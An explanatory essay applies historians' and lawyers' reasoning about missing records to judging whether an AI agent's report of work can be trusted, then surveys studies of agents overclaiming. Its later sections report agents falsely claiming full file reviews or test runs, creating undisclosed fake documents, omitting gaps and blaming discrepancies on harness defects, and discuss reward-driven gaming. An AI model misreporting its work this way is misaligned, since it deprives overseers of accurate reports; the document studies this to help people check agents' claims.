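In 1966, John Lange tried to turn the historians' rules into a valid deduction. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) lists the three conditions Lange took from the textbooks: a surviving document does not mention the event, its author meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. If all three are true, the event did not happen. The logic is the same as in "If it had rained, the street would be wet; the street is dry; so it did not rain."

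Historians can rarely be sure that the conditions hold. Lange refused to demand certainty in every case, because that would rule out many arguments that historians reasonably accept. But without certainty, the conclusion no longer follows deductively, and the argument depends on how probable the missing mention was. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, quotes Lange's worry that historians have to rely on hunches for that probability, because a historical event may be the only one of its type and so leave no frequency to count. Lange called for a historian and a specialist in probability to develop guidelines together.

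Lange's worry resembles Strevens's doubt about missing fossils. Both are less serious for agents, because agents run test suites often enough for someone to count how many of the runs appear in a log.

### Noticed, recorded and kept

In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew divided the problem into three questions, which Milstead sets out. If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how probable is it that they recorded it? And if they recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians know of it today?

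Let H be the hypothesis that the event happened, and let N, R and S stand for its being noticed, recorded and available today. E is the evidence that historians were hoping to find. Then:

P(E | H) ≥ P(N | H) × P(R | H and N) × P(S | H, N and R)

The left-hand side is the capture probability d. The vertical bar means "given", so each probability on the right is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. We can therefore multiply them without assuming that the steps are independent. The product is a minimum for d because the evidence might also reach historians by another route, such as a second author.

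McGrew's examples start with a disbelief of 0.50, meaning the historian thinks the event as likely as not. They also assume that nobody would have recorded the event if it had not happened, so the stray probability is zero. If each link has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.73. A real event would then go unmentioned 27% of the time, and silence raises disbelief to 1/(1 + 0.27), or 0.79. If each link has a probability of 0.67, the product is 0.30 and silence raises disbelief only to 1/(1 + 0.70), or 0.59.

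These results are lower than many people would guess. A link of 0.67 is twice as likely to hold as to fail, but three of them leave the historian almost undecided. To raise disbelief from 0.50 to 0.95, each link would need a probability of about 0.98. In the billing example, three links of 0.9 would raise the manager's probability that the agent's claim is false from 20% to 48%, so the claim would still be slightly more likely true than false.

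For an agent's log, noticing corresponds to instrumentation, which means that engineers have set up a program to detect an action. A harness detects commands that pass through its own tools, but it may not detect tests that start automatically on another company's server after the agent uploads its code. The agent could then truthfully report that the tests ran, even though the harness never detected them.

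A program can also detect an action without writing a lasting entry. The disk may be full, or the program may crash while the entry is still in memory. Some logging systems keep only a sample of events to save space. If a log keeps one event in ten, the capture probability is at most 0.10, however good the other links are, so a missing entry is almost no evidence that the action didn't happen.

The last link covers both keeping the entry and finding it. Even if the log survives, the colleague may search the wrong hour, for instance by looking up a 14:00 local-time run under 14:00 in a log that uses UTC, the international standard time.

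The capture probability through one log is the product of the probabilities of its links, so it can never exceed the lowest of them. An overseer with limited time should therefore work on the link that seems most doubtful. Raising a search's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 helps little if the harness detects only half of the test runs.

### Eusebius, Papias and claims at second hand

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes works out from a dog's silence that a thief was no stranger to the stable. Duncan points out that Holmes only inferred the silence, from the fact that nobody mentioned a bark. Holmes's reasoning assumes that the dog would have barked at a stranger and that the witnesses would have heard and mentioned any bark. Duncan notes that the dog might have been asleep, or the witnesses might not have been paying attention.

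A Victorian dispute about the Bible shows how weak such a chain can become. In *Supernatural Religion* (1874), Walter Cassels discussed Papias, a second-century bishop whose five books survive only in excerpts. Much of what historians know about them comes from the church history that Eusebius wrote about two hundred years later. Eusebius does not report that Papias referred to the Gospels of Luke or John, and Cassels inferred that Papias did not know them. He reasoned that a bishop would have known any gospel the church accepted, so these two either did not exist yet or had no authority.

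The scholar J. B. Lightfoot objected that this was a double inference. Cassels was relying on a book in which Eusebius did not report that Papias mentioned John's Gospel, rather than on a book by Papias himself.

Lightfoot then checked Eusebius's habits against books that still exist. Irenaeus, another early Christian writer, quotes Paul's letters more than two hundred times, and Theophilus of Antioch quotes the opening of John's Gospel and names John. Eusebius discusses which scriptures each of them used but mentions neither fact. If the works of Irenaeus had been lost, Cassels's reasoning would imply that Irenaeus did not know Paul's letters.

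Lightfoot worked out from such cases that when the church had always accepted a book, Eusebius passed on interesting stories about its origin but did not list the writers who quoted it. He listed them mainly for books whose place in the Bible was in dispute. So if anyone had disputed John's Gospel, Eusebius would have named the early writers who used it. Lightfoot concluded that Eusebius's silence was evidence in the Gospel's favour, and Briggs cites this as a fine example of silence that amounts to agreement. Some computer logs work the same way. If a program writes an entry only when a test fails, a successful run produces an empty log.

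Some scholars dated the Book of Job to before Moses because it doesn't mention the laws of Moses. Briggs replies that Proverbs doesn't mention them either, and nobody dates Proverbs that early. If a log has no entry for a disputed test run, an overseer can similarly check whether it has entries for runs that certainly took place.

Milstead puts the dispute into numbers by giving McGrew's three links to each writer.

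| Link | Papias | Eusebius |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the church accepted the two Gospels | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recorded it, having noticed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Record survived, if written | 1 | 0.25 |

The figures for noticing are high because both men were well-informed bishops. The figures for recording are low because Papias was collecting sayings passed on by word of mouth, not reviewing books, and because of what Lightfoot had shown about Eusebius. Milstead considers 0.4 generous for both. Multiplying all six figures gives a capture probability of about 0.036, so the silence raises disbelief from 0.50 to about 0.51.

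Milstead's figure of 0.25 is questionable. It is based on how rarely ancient Greek documents survive, but Eusebius's history, whose omissions Cassels was arguing from, did survive. Changing the figure to 1 gives a capture probability of 0.14 and raises disbelief only to 0.54. The conclusion depends mainly on the two figures for recording. If both were 0.95, as Cassels's confidence would require, disbelief would reach 0.84. Lightfoot was therefore right to concentrate on what Eusebius meant to record.

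Overseers meet the same structure whenever one agent summarises another. Suppose the manager wants to know whether a subagent backed up the customer database before the repair. The main agent's report doesn't mention a backup. If there was one, the news had to pass through the following steps, with illustrative probabilities:

- The subagent received a message that the backup had succeeded (0.95).
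- It mentioned the backup in its final message (0.6).
- The harness delivered that message in full (0.99).
- The main agent took note of it (0.9).
- The main agent included it in a short report to the manager (0.4).

The capture probability is the product of these, about 0.20. If the manager initially put the probability that there was no backup at 0.50, the report's silence raises it only to 0.56. If the manager instead searches the subagent's transcript, with a capture probability of 0.98, and finds no backup command, it rises to 0.98. Searching the earlier record avoids the steps at which two agents decided what to pass on.

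### "If that were true I would have heard about it"

People make similar inferences about the news every day. Someone who has heard nothing about an earthquake in the capital assumes that there hasn't been one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls the relation that justifies this coverage, and discusses it in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the names of the five conditions that Goldberg sets. Roughly, they are as follows:

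- Source existence: there is a source that deals with such matters.
- Reliable coverage: the source would find out about the event and report it.
- Sufficient interval: enough time has passed for it to do so.
- Silence: the person has come across no such report.
- Receptivity: the person would have come across a report if there had been one.

The condition about time is easy to overlook with logs. If a company's log server collects entries once an hour, a search at 17:10 may find no trace of a test run that ended at 17:05. Finding nothing at 18:10 would be much better evidence that the test never ran. Receptivity matters when an overseer relies on alerts. A manager who has muted the alert channel can't infer anything from not receiving one.

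Pedersen and Kallestrup develop coverage into a principle that implies that, within a well-covered subject, lacking good evidence for a claim gives a person good evidence against it. Suppose that for a high proportion of statements on some subject, a person who relies on a certain source has evidence for the statement if and only if it is true. If the source has supplied no evidence for a statement, then by the principle the statement is not true, so its denial is true. The principle also applies to the denial, so the person has evidence for the denial.

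In the terms used for agents, the principle requires a capture probability close to 1 and a stray probability close to 0. The second requirement matters because well-informed sources sometimes report things that didn't happen. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush in 2012, while he was still alive.

A log could capture "a high proportion" of what a company's agents do, say 98%, and still miss every command they run on remote machines, if those commands make up only 2% of the total. The manager therefore needs the capture probability for test runs on the type of machine the agent used, not an average over all activity.

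Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss Axel Gelfert's condition that evidence must also spread beyond the source that first detects it, as when a reporter informs a global news agency and national agencies pass the story on. In Milstead's terms, each agency adds another set of links. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with Gelfert and argue that their own account of coverage already implies his condition.

Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, connects Goldberg's coverage with Douglas Walton's work on when people are entitled to close an argument. For Walton, this depends on rules for the exchange between the people arguing. Hundleby regards coverage as a special case with very little exchange, in which someone dismisses a surprising claim without questioning anybody, because they would have heard of it if it were true. A newspaper reader can often do no more than that, but a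 manager can usually ask the agent where it ran the tests or ask an engineer which machines the log covers. Asking takes a minute, so there is little reason to settle a doubtful case on general coverage alone.

### Missing receipts and jars in the dark

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which covers statements that people made outside the courtroom, but they make an exception for business records. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7) extends that exception to missing entries. A party may use the absence of an entry to show that something did not happen if the business regularly recorded matters of that kind. The opponent can have the evidence excluded by showing that the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

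*§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. To prove the theft, a prosecutor must show that no customer had rented the car at the time. An employee can testify that a search of the company's computer found no rental. The rule's drafters considered a missing entry satisfactory evidence when the record would ordinarily mention the matter.

A North Carolina embezzlement case from 2002, *State v. Frierson*, is closer to an agent's false report. UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* says the court allowed bank statements as evidence that some purported deposits were missing. A claim to have deposited money resembles an agent's claim to have run a test suite, and in both cases a separate organisation or program keeps the record that would show it.

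The rule has to be read together with Rule 803(6), on ordinary business records, which requires a custodian or another qualified witness to explain how the business made and kept its records, or certify it in writing. A colleague who reports "no test run found" could reasonably have to explain how the log was made and kept. For public records, Rule 803(10) requires testimony or a certificate that a "diligent search" failed to find the entry, according to U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*.

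Meeting these conditions gets the evidence into court, but the jury can still decide that the clerk forgot to enter the rental. The word "regularly" also covers records of very different quality, since it fits both a shop that records 90% of its sales and one that records 99.9%. If both shops almost never record a sale that didn't happen, then at the first shop a missing receipt is about 10 times as likely if there was no sale as if there was one. At the second shop, it is about 1,000 times as likely.

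The article on the North Carolina rules describes a silence that proves little. Its author searched for criminal appeals in the state that cited either rule on missing entries and found none, but remembers using both in trials. It would therefore be wrong to infer, by the logic of the rules, that lawyers never use them. Most uses of a rule never lead to an appeal about it, so appeal decisions are not a regular record of what lawyers do at trial.

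Indian philosophers reached a similar condition. Some schools treat non-perception (*anupalabdhi*) as a separate source of knowledge, through which a person knows that there is no jar on the table. According to Hindupedia, non-perception proves absence only when the person would have perceived the thing if it had been there. Someone who sees no jar in a dark room therefore can't tell whether one is there.

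Philosophers of the Mīmāṃsā school held that a person "would have perceived" the jar only if everything needed to perceive it was in place, except for the jar itself and whatever depends on it. There had to be light and a working eye, for example. Similarly, everything needed to produce the log entry should have been in place except the test run. If the logging program lacked permission to write, the colleague can't conclude from the missing entry that the test wasn't run.

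### Arguing that a trace would have survived

Geologists and archaeologists can't check how their records were configured, so they have to argue from how the physical world works that an event would have left a lasting trace. Such arguments also help when nobody knows exactly how a log worked.

Brewer reports that the earliest known use of the slogan about absence of evidence is in an 1895 article by the geologist Thomas Sheppard. Henry Howorth had suggested that Danish pirates brought some out-of-place boulders to England as anchors for their ships. If a glacier had carried them, he asked, where was the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves at its front? Sheppard answered that someone might already have found such a ridge, and that in any case absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. He credited the phrase to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

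Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders as it melted. Bell replied that a sea at that level would have left several kinds of traces in countless places across the country, so that where some kinds were missing, others would turn up. The supposed traces were so few and so oddly distributed that he attributed them to other causes. He also considered and rejected the possibility that glaciers had later scraped the rest away.

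Bell's argument works best for large events. If an agent claims to have moved 40,000 customer accounts to a new database, the move should have changed the database, the backups and the next day's billing totals. An accident might explain one missing trace, but it is unlikely to explain the absence of all of them. An agent that claims to have looked at one account may have left only a single line in one log, so a missing trace is weaker evidence against its claim.

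Brewer summarises a related argument that Efraim Wallach makes about archaeology. Human settlements leave a lot of material that is easy to tell from its natural surroundings, and stone and pottery rarely perish. If a careful excavation finds no such material, the excavators have good reason to think that nobody settled there. A file that an agent saves under a unique name in permanent storage is similarly durable and easy to identify. Temporary output with a common name such as "results.txt" may disappear, and if it survives, the colleague may not be able to tell which session produced it.

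In a harder case, the geologist Robert Stern argues that plate tectonics, the movement of large pieces of the Earth's crust, was not operating during some very long periods. His evidence is the absence of three kinds of rock that many geologists think form only when plates move: blueschist, ophiolites and rocks formed under ultra-high pressure. Critics reply that such rocks may have formed and then eroded away. Brewer describes two of Stern's arguments in response.

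Erosion affects the three kinds of rock differently, so if it had destroyed most of the evidence, their quantities should rise and fall separately over time. Geologists find that they rise and fall together, which suggests that the changes reflect how much rock formed. An overseer could make the same comparison with records that disappear for different reasons. A company might delete transcripts after 30 days and results files whenever disk space runs low. If both show test runs on Monday and Thursday but none on Tuesday or Wednesday, these two deletion rules are unlikely to be the cause of the gap. Brewer notes the possible objection that some other process could have destroyed all three kinds of rock equally. Similarly, the company might have lost both kinds of record when a disk that held them failed.

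Stern also argues from a gap in the record. Evidence of plate tectonics survives from the Orosirian period, about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, and from the Neoproterozoic, which began about 1 billion years ago, but is missing from the Mesoproterozoic between them. If rocks from the earlier and later periods survived well, Mesoproterozoic rocks should have too, so Stern infers that there was little tectonic activity then. Brewer points out that this assumes the forces that destroy rock were much the same throughout. A catastrophe confined to the Mesoproterozoic could have destroyed the evidence from that period and left the rest.

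The same reasoning applies to a gap in a log. Suppose the agent says it ran the billing tests at about 14:15. The company's activity log has normal entries until 14:05 and from 14:30, but none in between. The logging program was working on both sides of the gap, so it was probably working at 14:15 too. If past records suggest that the log captures 97% of activity in such intervals, and 1% of the time it shows a test run that didn't happen, the silence multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 33. The manager's probability that it is false rises from 20% to 89%.

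But something that happened during the gap, possibly the test run itself, may have stopped the logging program. A full suite can use so much memory that the operating system shuts down other programs, including the logger. If this happens in 30% of full test runs, the log captures at most 70% of them, even though it captures 97% of activity in general. The silence then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by at most about 3.3, which brings the probability that it is false to at most 45%.

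Evidence from inside the gap can help the manager choose between these figures. Many logging programs write a short entry, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals to show that they are still running. If heartbeats appear every minute from 14:05 to 14:30, the program did not shut down, and the missing test run counts heavily against the agent. If the heartbeats stop at 14:06 and a start-up message appears at 14:29, the log could not have recorded a run at 14:15. Numbered entries are less useful. If entry 4,811 comes just before the gap and entry 4,812 just after it, probably nobody deleted anything in between, but the numbers would also be unbroken if the program had shut down.

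## How often agents report work their records do not show

In the billing example, the manager assumed that 20% of reports like the agent's were false. Several recent studies have measured rates of false reports. Some give the share of failed tasks that agents claimed were successful, while others give the share of success claims that were false. The manager needs the second kind of figure as a starting probability, because the manager has a claim and doesn't know whether the agent did the work. The two figures can differ widely. If an agent fails 5% of its tasks and always claims success, the first figure is 100% and the second is 5%.

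### OverclaimBench

The most detailed measurement is OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. It has five scenarios in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two involve checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents.

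The reviews were long but feasible. Even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the proprietary models. The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents to lie. The prompt asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The total was 1,140 runs.

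The researchers worked out from the tool results which files each agent had touched, counting a file if even one of its unique lines appeared. If an agent had left any file untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read its final message and saved brief and put the run into one of three categories:

- **Admission:** the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 said in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the main group it hadn't read.
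- **Omission:** the agent neither disclosed the gap nor explicitly claimed a full review. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent never opened 85 of them.
- **Explicit overclaim:** the agent falsely claimed a full review. Claude Sonnet 5 said it had read all 240 proof files in full after opening one.

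Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In their reports on those runs, they admitted the gap 152 times, omitted it 213 times and explicitly overclaimed 409 times. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups of reports misleading, and these reports make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The table shows the results for each model. Its last column is calculated from the published counts, as explained below the table.

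| Model | Runs that touched every file | Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | Highest possible share of true completeness claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 100 | 83% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 59% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 75% | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 of 100 | 76% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 of 100 | 96% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 of 100 | 90% | 39% |
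| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 of 100 | 95% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 of 100 | 65% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 of 100 | 67% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 of 100 | 85% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 of 100 | 82% | 51% |

### How many claims of a complete review were true?

The 80.4% is a rate among incomplete reviews, so the manager can't use it as a starting probability. But the same counts put a limit on that probability. The agents made 409 false claims of completeness and touched every file in 366 runs, so at most 366 claims of completeness were true. If all 366 of those reports claimed completeness, about 47% of the 775 total claims were true. If some didn't, the share was lower.

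A claim counts as true here if the agent saw at least one line of each file, which is a lenient standard. Agents saw every unique line in only 19.3% of runs, or about 220. If the claim means that the agent read every file in full, at most about 220 of the 629 claims (35%) were true.

Many reports make no explicit claim about completeness. Their silence is weak evidence that the agent found no gap, because agents admitted only 152 of 774 gaps, or about 20%. Before reading a report, a manager would give the review a 32% chance of having touched every file, and finding that the report mentions no gap raises that chance only to 37%. Grok-4.6 is the clearest case. It made few explicit claims, so those it made were relatively reliable, but it left most of its gaps unmentioned. Only 18 of its 80 reports that mentioned no gap came from complete reviews.

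The researchers had planted defects in each set of files and checked whether the final reports identified them. Runs that touched every file missed the fewest, 342 of 1,055 (32.4%). The omission runs missed 42.0%, and runs that explicitly overclaimed missed 720 of 1,237 (58.2%). Runs that admitted a gap had warned their readers, but they missed the most, at 76.8%.

The agents probably missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A false claim of completeness therefore doesn't cause the agent to miss defects, but it removes the reader's reason to look again.

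### What changes when agents have to delegate

Smyth and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on delegation with six Claude and GPT models. In half of the 1,200 runs, the prompt required the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents, and in the other half it forbade this.

Delegation raised the number of reviews that touched every file from 258 of 600 to 405 of 600, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

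That last figure is not a reason for a manager to trust delegating agents less, because far fewer reviews were incomplete when agents delegated. There were 195 instead of 342, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Explicit overclaims fell from 207 to 98. By the same calculation as before, at most 55% of completeness claims were true when the agents worked alone, and at most 81% when they delegated.

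So the claims probably became more believable because the agents finished the work more often. The agents did not become more willing to admit what they had left out, possibly because a main agent sees only its subagents' final messages and may not know that one of them skipped a file.

### How far the OverclaimBench figures apply

These rates come from five demanding tasks. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and used large sets of files with scattered defects partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks. The billing repair, with one command to run and 212 results to read, is much less tedious than a review of 519 documents, so a manager who took 53% as the probability that the test-suite claim was false would probably be too suspicious.

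Using a model as judge is a smaller worry. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Resampling the verdicts moved the main rates by less than one percentage point. This shows the judge was consistent, though it could have made the same mistake eight times. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report explicitly overclaimed or merely omitted the gap, which affects the 47% figure but not the 80.4%.

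The lenient file count, by contrast, understates how often agents overclaimed. An agent that saw one line of every file and claimed to have read them all in full did not count as overclaiming.

### Tasks that agents failed

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not properly complete. In some tasks, the tool for reading a file was broken. In others, the file lacked the answer, or the agent had no tool for downloading a document it was supposed to analyse.

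When the reading tool was broken, the agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the document did not exist online, they created a fake local copy without disclosing it in 45% of cases. All these models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. A manager also can't use them to estimate how many claims of success are true, because every such claim in these tasks was false by design.

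*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined the 45 of 63 tasks that the Kimi K3 model failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks for agents. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in every report it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy while checking its work but blamed it on something else, such as a defect in its own test harness. Even if the agent succeeded at the other 18 tasks and made the same claim each time, only 18 of its 53 claims (34%) were true.

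How often agents falsely claim success after failing also varies greatly with the setting. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) cites an earlier study by Laksh Advani, which found that agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of failures on tasks where only the agent could change the simulated environment. When the user could change it too, the figure was 3%. In another set of tasks, where the agents assessed their own work, it was 75.8%.

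For their own study, Vasudevan and colleagues built 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for instance by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker, getting a prescription and placing the order. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, and a program checked whether they had reached every required outcome. Reviewers who couldn't see the results then read the agents' final summaries.

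Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from unfinished cases, so their claims were false. The rate varied widely by model. Claims by Claude Opus 5 were right 88% of the time, while those by the older Claude Haiku 4.5 were right only 30% of the time. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which summaries counted as clear claims, and they set aside another 34% that mixed finished and unfinished work.

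Claude Opus 5's completion claims were right 88% of the time in the patient cases and at most 52% of the time in OverclaimBench. This gap shows that a manager can't use one reliability figure for a model on every task. It doesn't measure a change in honesty, because the two studies define completion differently.

### "I have searched enough"

An agent that reports finding nothing may have stopped looking too early, and agents seem to be poor judges of when to stop. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in simulated stores that steered them towards worse products. The agents that failed had often compared only a few visible options, while the successful ones had searched more widely. Both groups frequently said they had searched enough.

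If agents say they did the work about equally often whether or not they did it, their statement isn't corroboration. In the hardest version of the test, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 50 times. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements, but the best one was on a later page.

*DoGBench* (2026) cites a study, SeekBench, in which search agents answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. An agent can stop too early without claiming to have been thorough, so this figure isn't a rate of false reports. It is still a reason to check how many pages or files an agent opened before accepting "I found nothing".

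### Reports from ordinary coding work

The billing repair is closer to everyday programming than to any of these tests. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection recorded by developers who agreed to share their logs. They compared the claims in one report per session with the preceding conversation and tool records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or that went beyond what the records established. Annotators did not call a claim unfaithful solely because a test was missing.

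A manager who cares about one claim needs the rate per claim, which is lower than the rate per report because each report contains several claims. Yang and colleagues don't state this rate, but their results for an automatic detector imply it. The detector flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and 2.2% of the faithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These figures imply that about 20.5% of the claims were unfaithful, or about 484 of the 2,356 tested.

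That happens to be very close to the 20% in the billing example, but it averages over different kinds of claim. In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged.

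This suggests that in ordinary work "the billing fault is gone" is more likely to be false than "I ran the tests". It isn't proof, because users notice software that still fails more easily than a test run that never happened. If it is right, checking the records for missing actions will overlook most false claims. The agent that wrote "Done" had left real traces of a merge, a test run and a push, so the manager would have had to check the pull request itself.

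Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used the same collection to measure how much of an agent's work its report mentions. Their 5,851 sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. In the sessions with both a final report and a log of actions, the report mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

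A manager can infer almost nothing from a report's failure to mention an ordinary action. The probability that a report mentions an action that happened is 0.094, so an omission is at most 1.10 times as likely if the action didn't happen as if it did. An important action such as a database backup may well be more likely to be mentioned, but the study doesn't measure that separately.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims but could not get a reliable count. A language model compared claims with the logs when simple matching rules couldn't settle them. To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of its cases by hand without seeing its verdicts. They found support for 36 of the claims, while the model had found support for 66. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They therefore concluded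 only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the model's figure of 35.3%.

The 36 of 99 isn't a usable rate either, because the sample deliberately included cases from each of the model's verdict categories. In one case, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only commands that searched the text of the test files. A colleague searching the commands for the word "test" would have found many matches but no test runs.

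Small, simple tasks produce fewer reporting problems. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* ran 14 combinations of model and coding tool 18 times each on small repositories. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. However, with only 18 runs, an agent that did one of these things 10% of the time would still have a 15% chance of never doing so.

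According to Smyth and colleagues, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which agents and developers came into conflict. This widely quoted figure is a share of those conflicts, not of all agent reports, so it doesn't measure how likely a given report is to be false.

The table collects the figures that can serve as a starting probability.

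| Study | Claim | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, 12 models | The agent reviewed every file | at least 53% |
| Smyth and colleagues, delegation forbidden | The agent reviewed every file | at least 45% |
| Smyth and colleagues, delegation required | The agent reviewed every file | at least 19% |
| *Finding the Right Fit* | The agent verified every requirement | at least 66% |
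| Vasudevan and colleagues | The case is complete | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues | Any claim about coding work | about 20%, including unsupported claims |

The manager's starting estimate of the chance that the claim is false matters most when the record is incomplete. If the colleague searches a complete transcript and finds no test command, a starting estimate of 20% rises to about 92%, and one of 53% rises to 98%. If the colleague searches only the main transcript, without the subagents' calls, and finds no test command, those estimates rise only to 26% and 61%.

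### From o3 to the newest models

Agents were inventing actions well before these studies. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as confirmation that models claim actions they never took. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that, during training, had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

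The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. In OverclaimBench, they still explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and 93.6% of their reports on those runs were misleading.

Those models are no longer the newest either, and there are signs of improvement. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, a category broader than false reports. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, reports "sharply lower rates of fabricating completed work". OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

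Progress hasn't been uniform. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Following such an instruction is different from inventing a test run without being asked, so the manager can't use this finding to estimate how often agents make false reports.

A developer's own figures can also differ greatly from those of outside researchers. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 summarized its coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 explicitly overclaimed in 39 of 100 runs. The two Fable 5 figures can both be right because the tasks differ. A manager who uses Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra shouldn't assume that either figure still applies,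 and would learn more by checking a few dozen of the agent's reports at their own company.

### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, both involving reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Perhaps agents report work they didn't do because graders reward apparent success. A grader who reads only the final report can't tell a finished review from a convincing description of one. Claiming to have read 519 documents takes much less work than reading them and gets the same score, while admitting they weren't read may get a lower one. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to track.

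Alternatively, training may never have rewarded false claims. If the training tasks were so short that the model always finished them, every claim of completion would have been true. A model that had learned to finish the work would have behaved identically to one that had learned only to report it finished, and the two would differ only when given a task too tedious to complete. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but leads to different behavior later.

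OverclaimBench can't separate these explanations, because both predict false claims on long reviews. Smyth and colleagues also cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that cheating is concentrated on the hardest tasks, but both explanations predict that too. The explanations differ about what happened in training. The training records should contain false reports with high scores if graders rewarded apparent success, but few or none if the cause was misgeneralization.

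OpenAI's account of o3 is therefore evidence for the first explanation, at least for that model. Yang and colleagues describe another case, in which a model called Qwen-AgentWorld learned to predict what tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Some graders are harder to fool. In a different test that they cite, a persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

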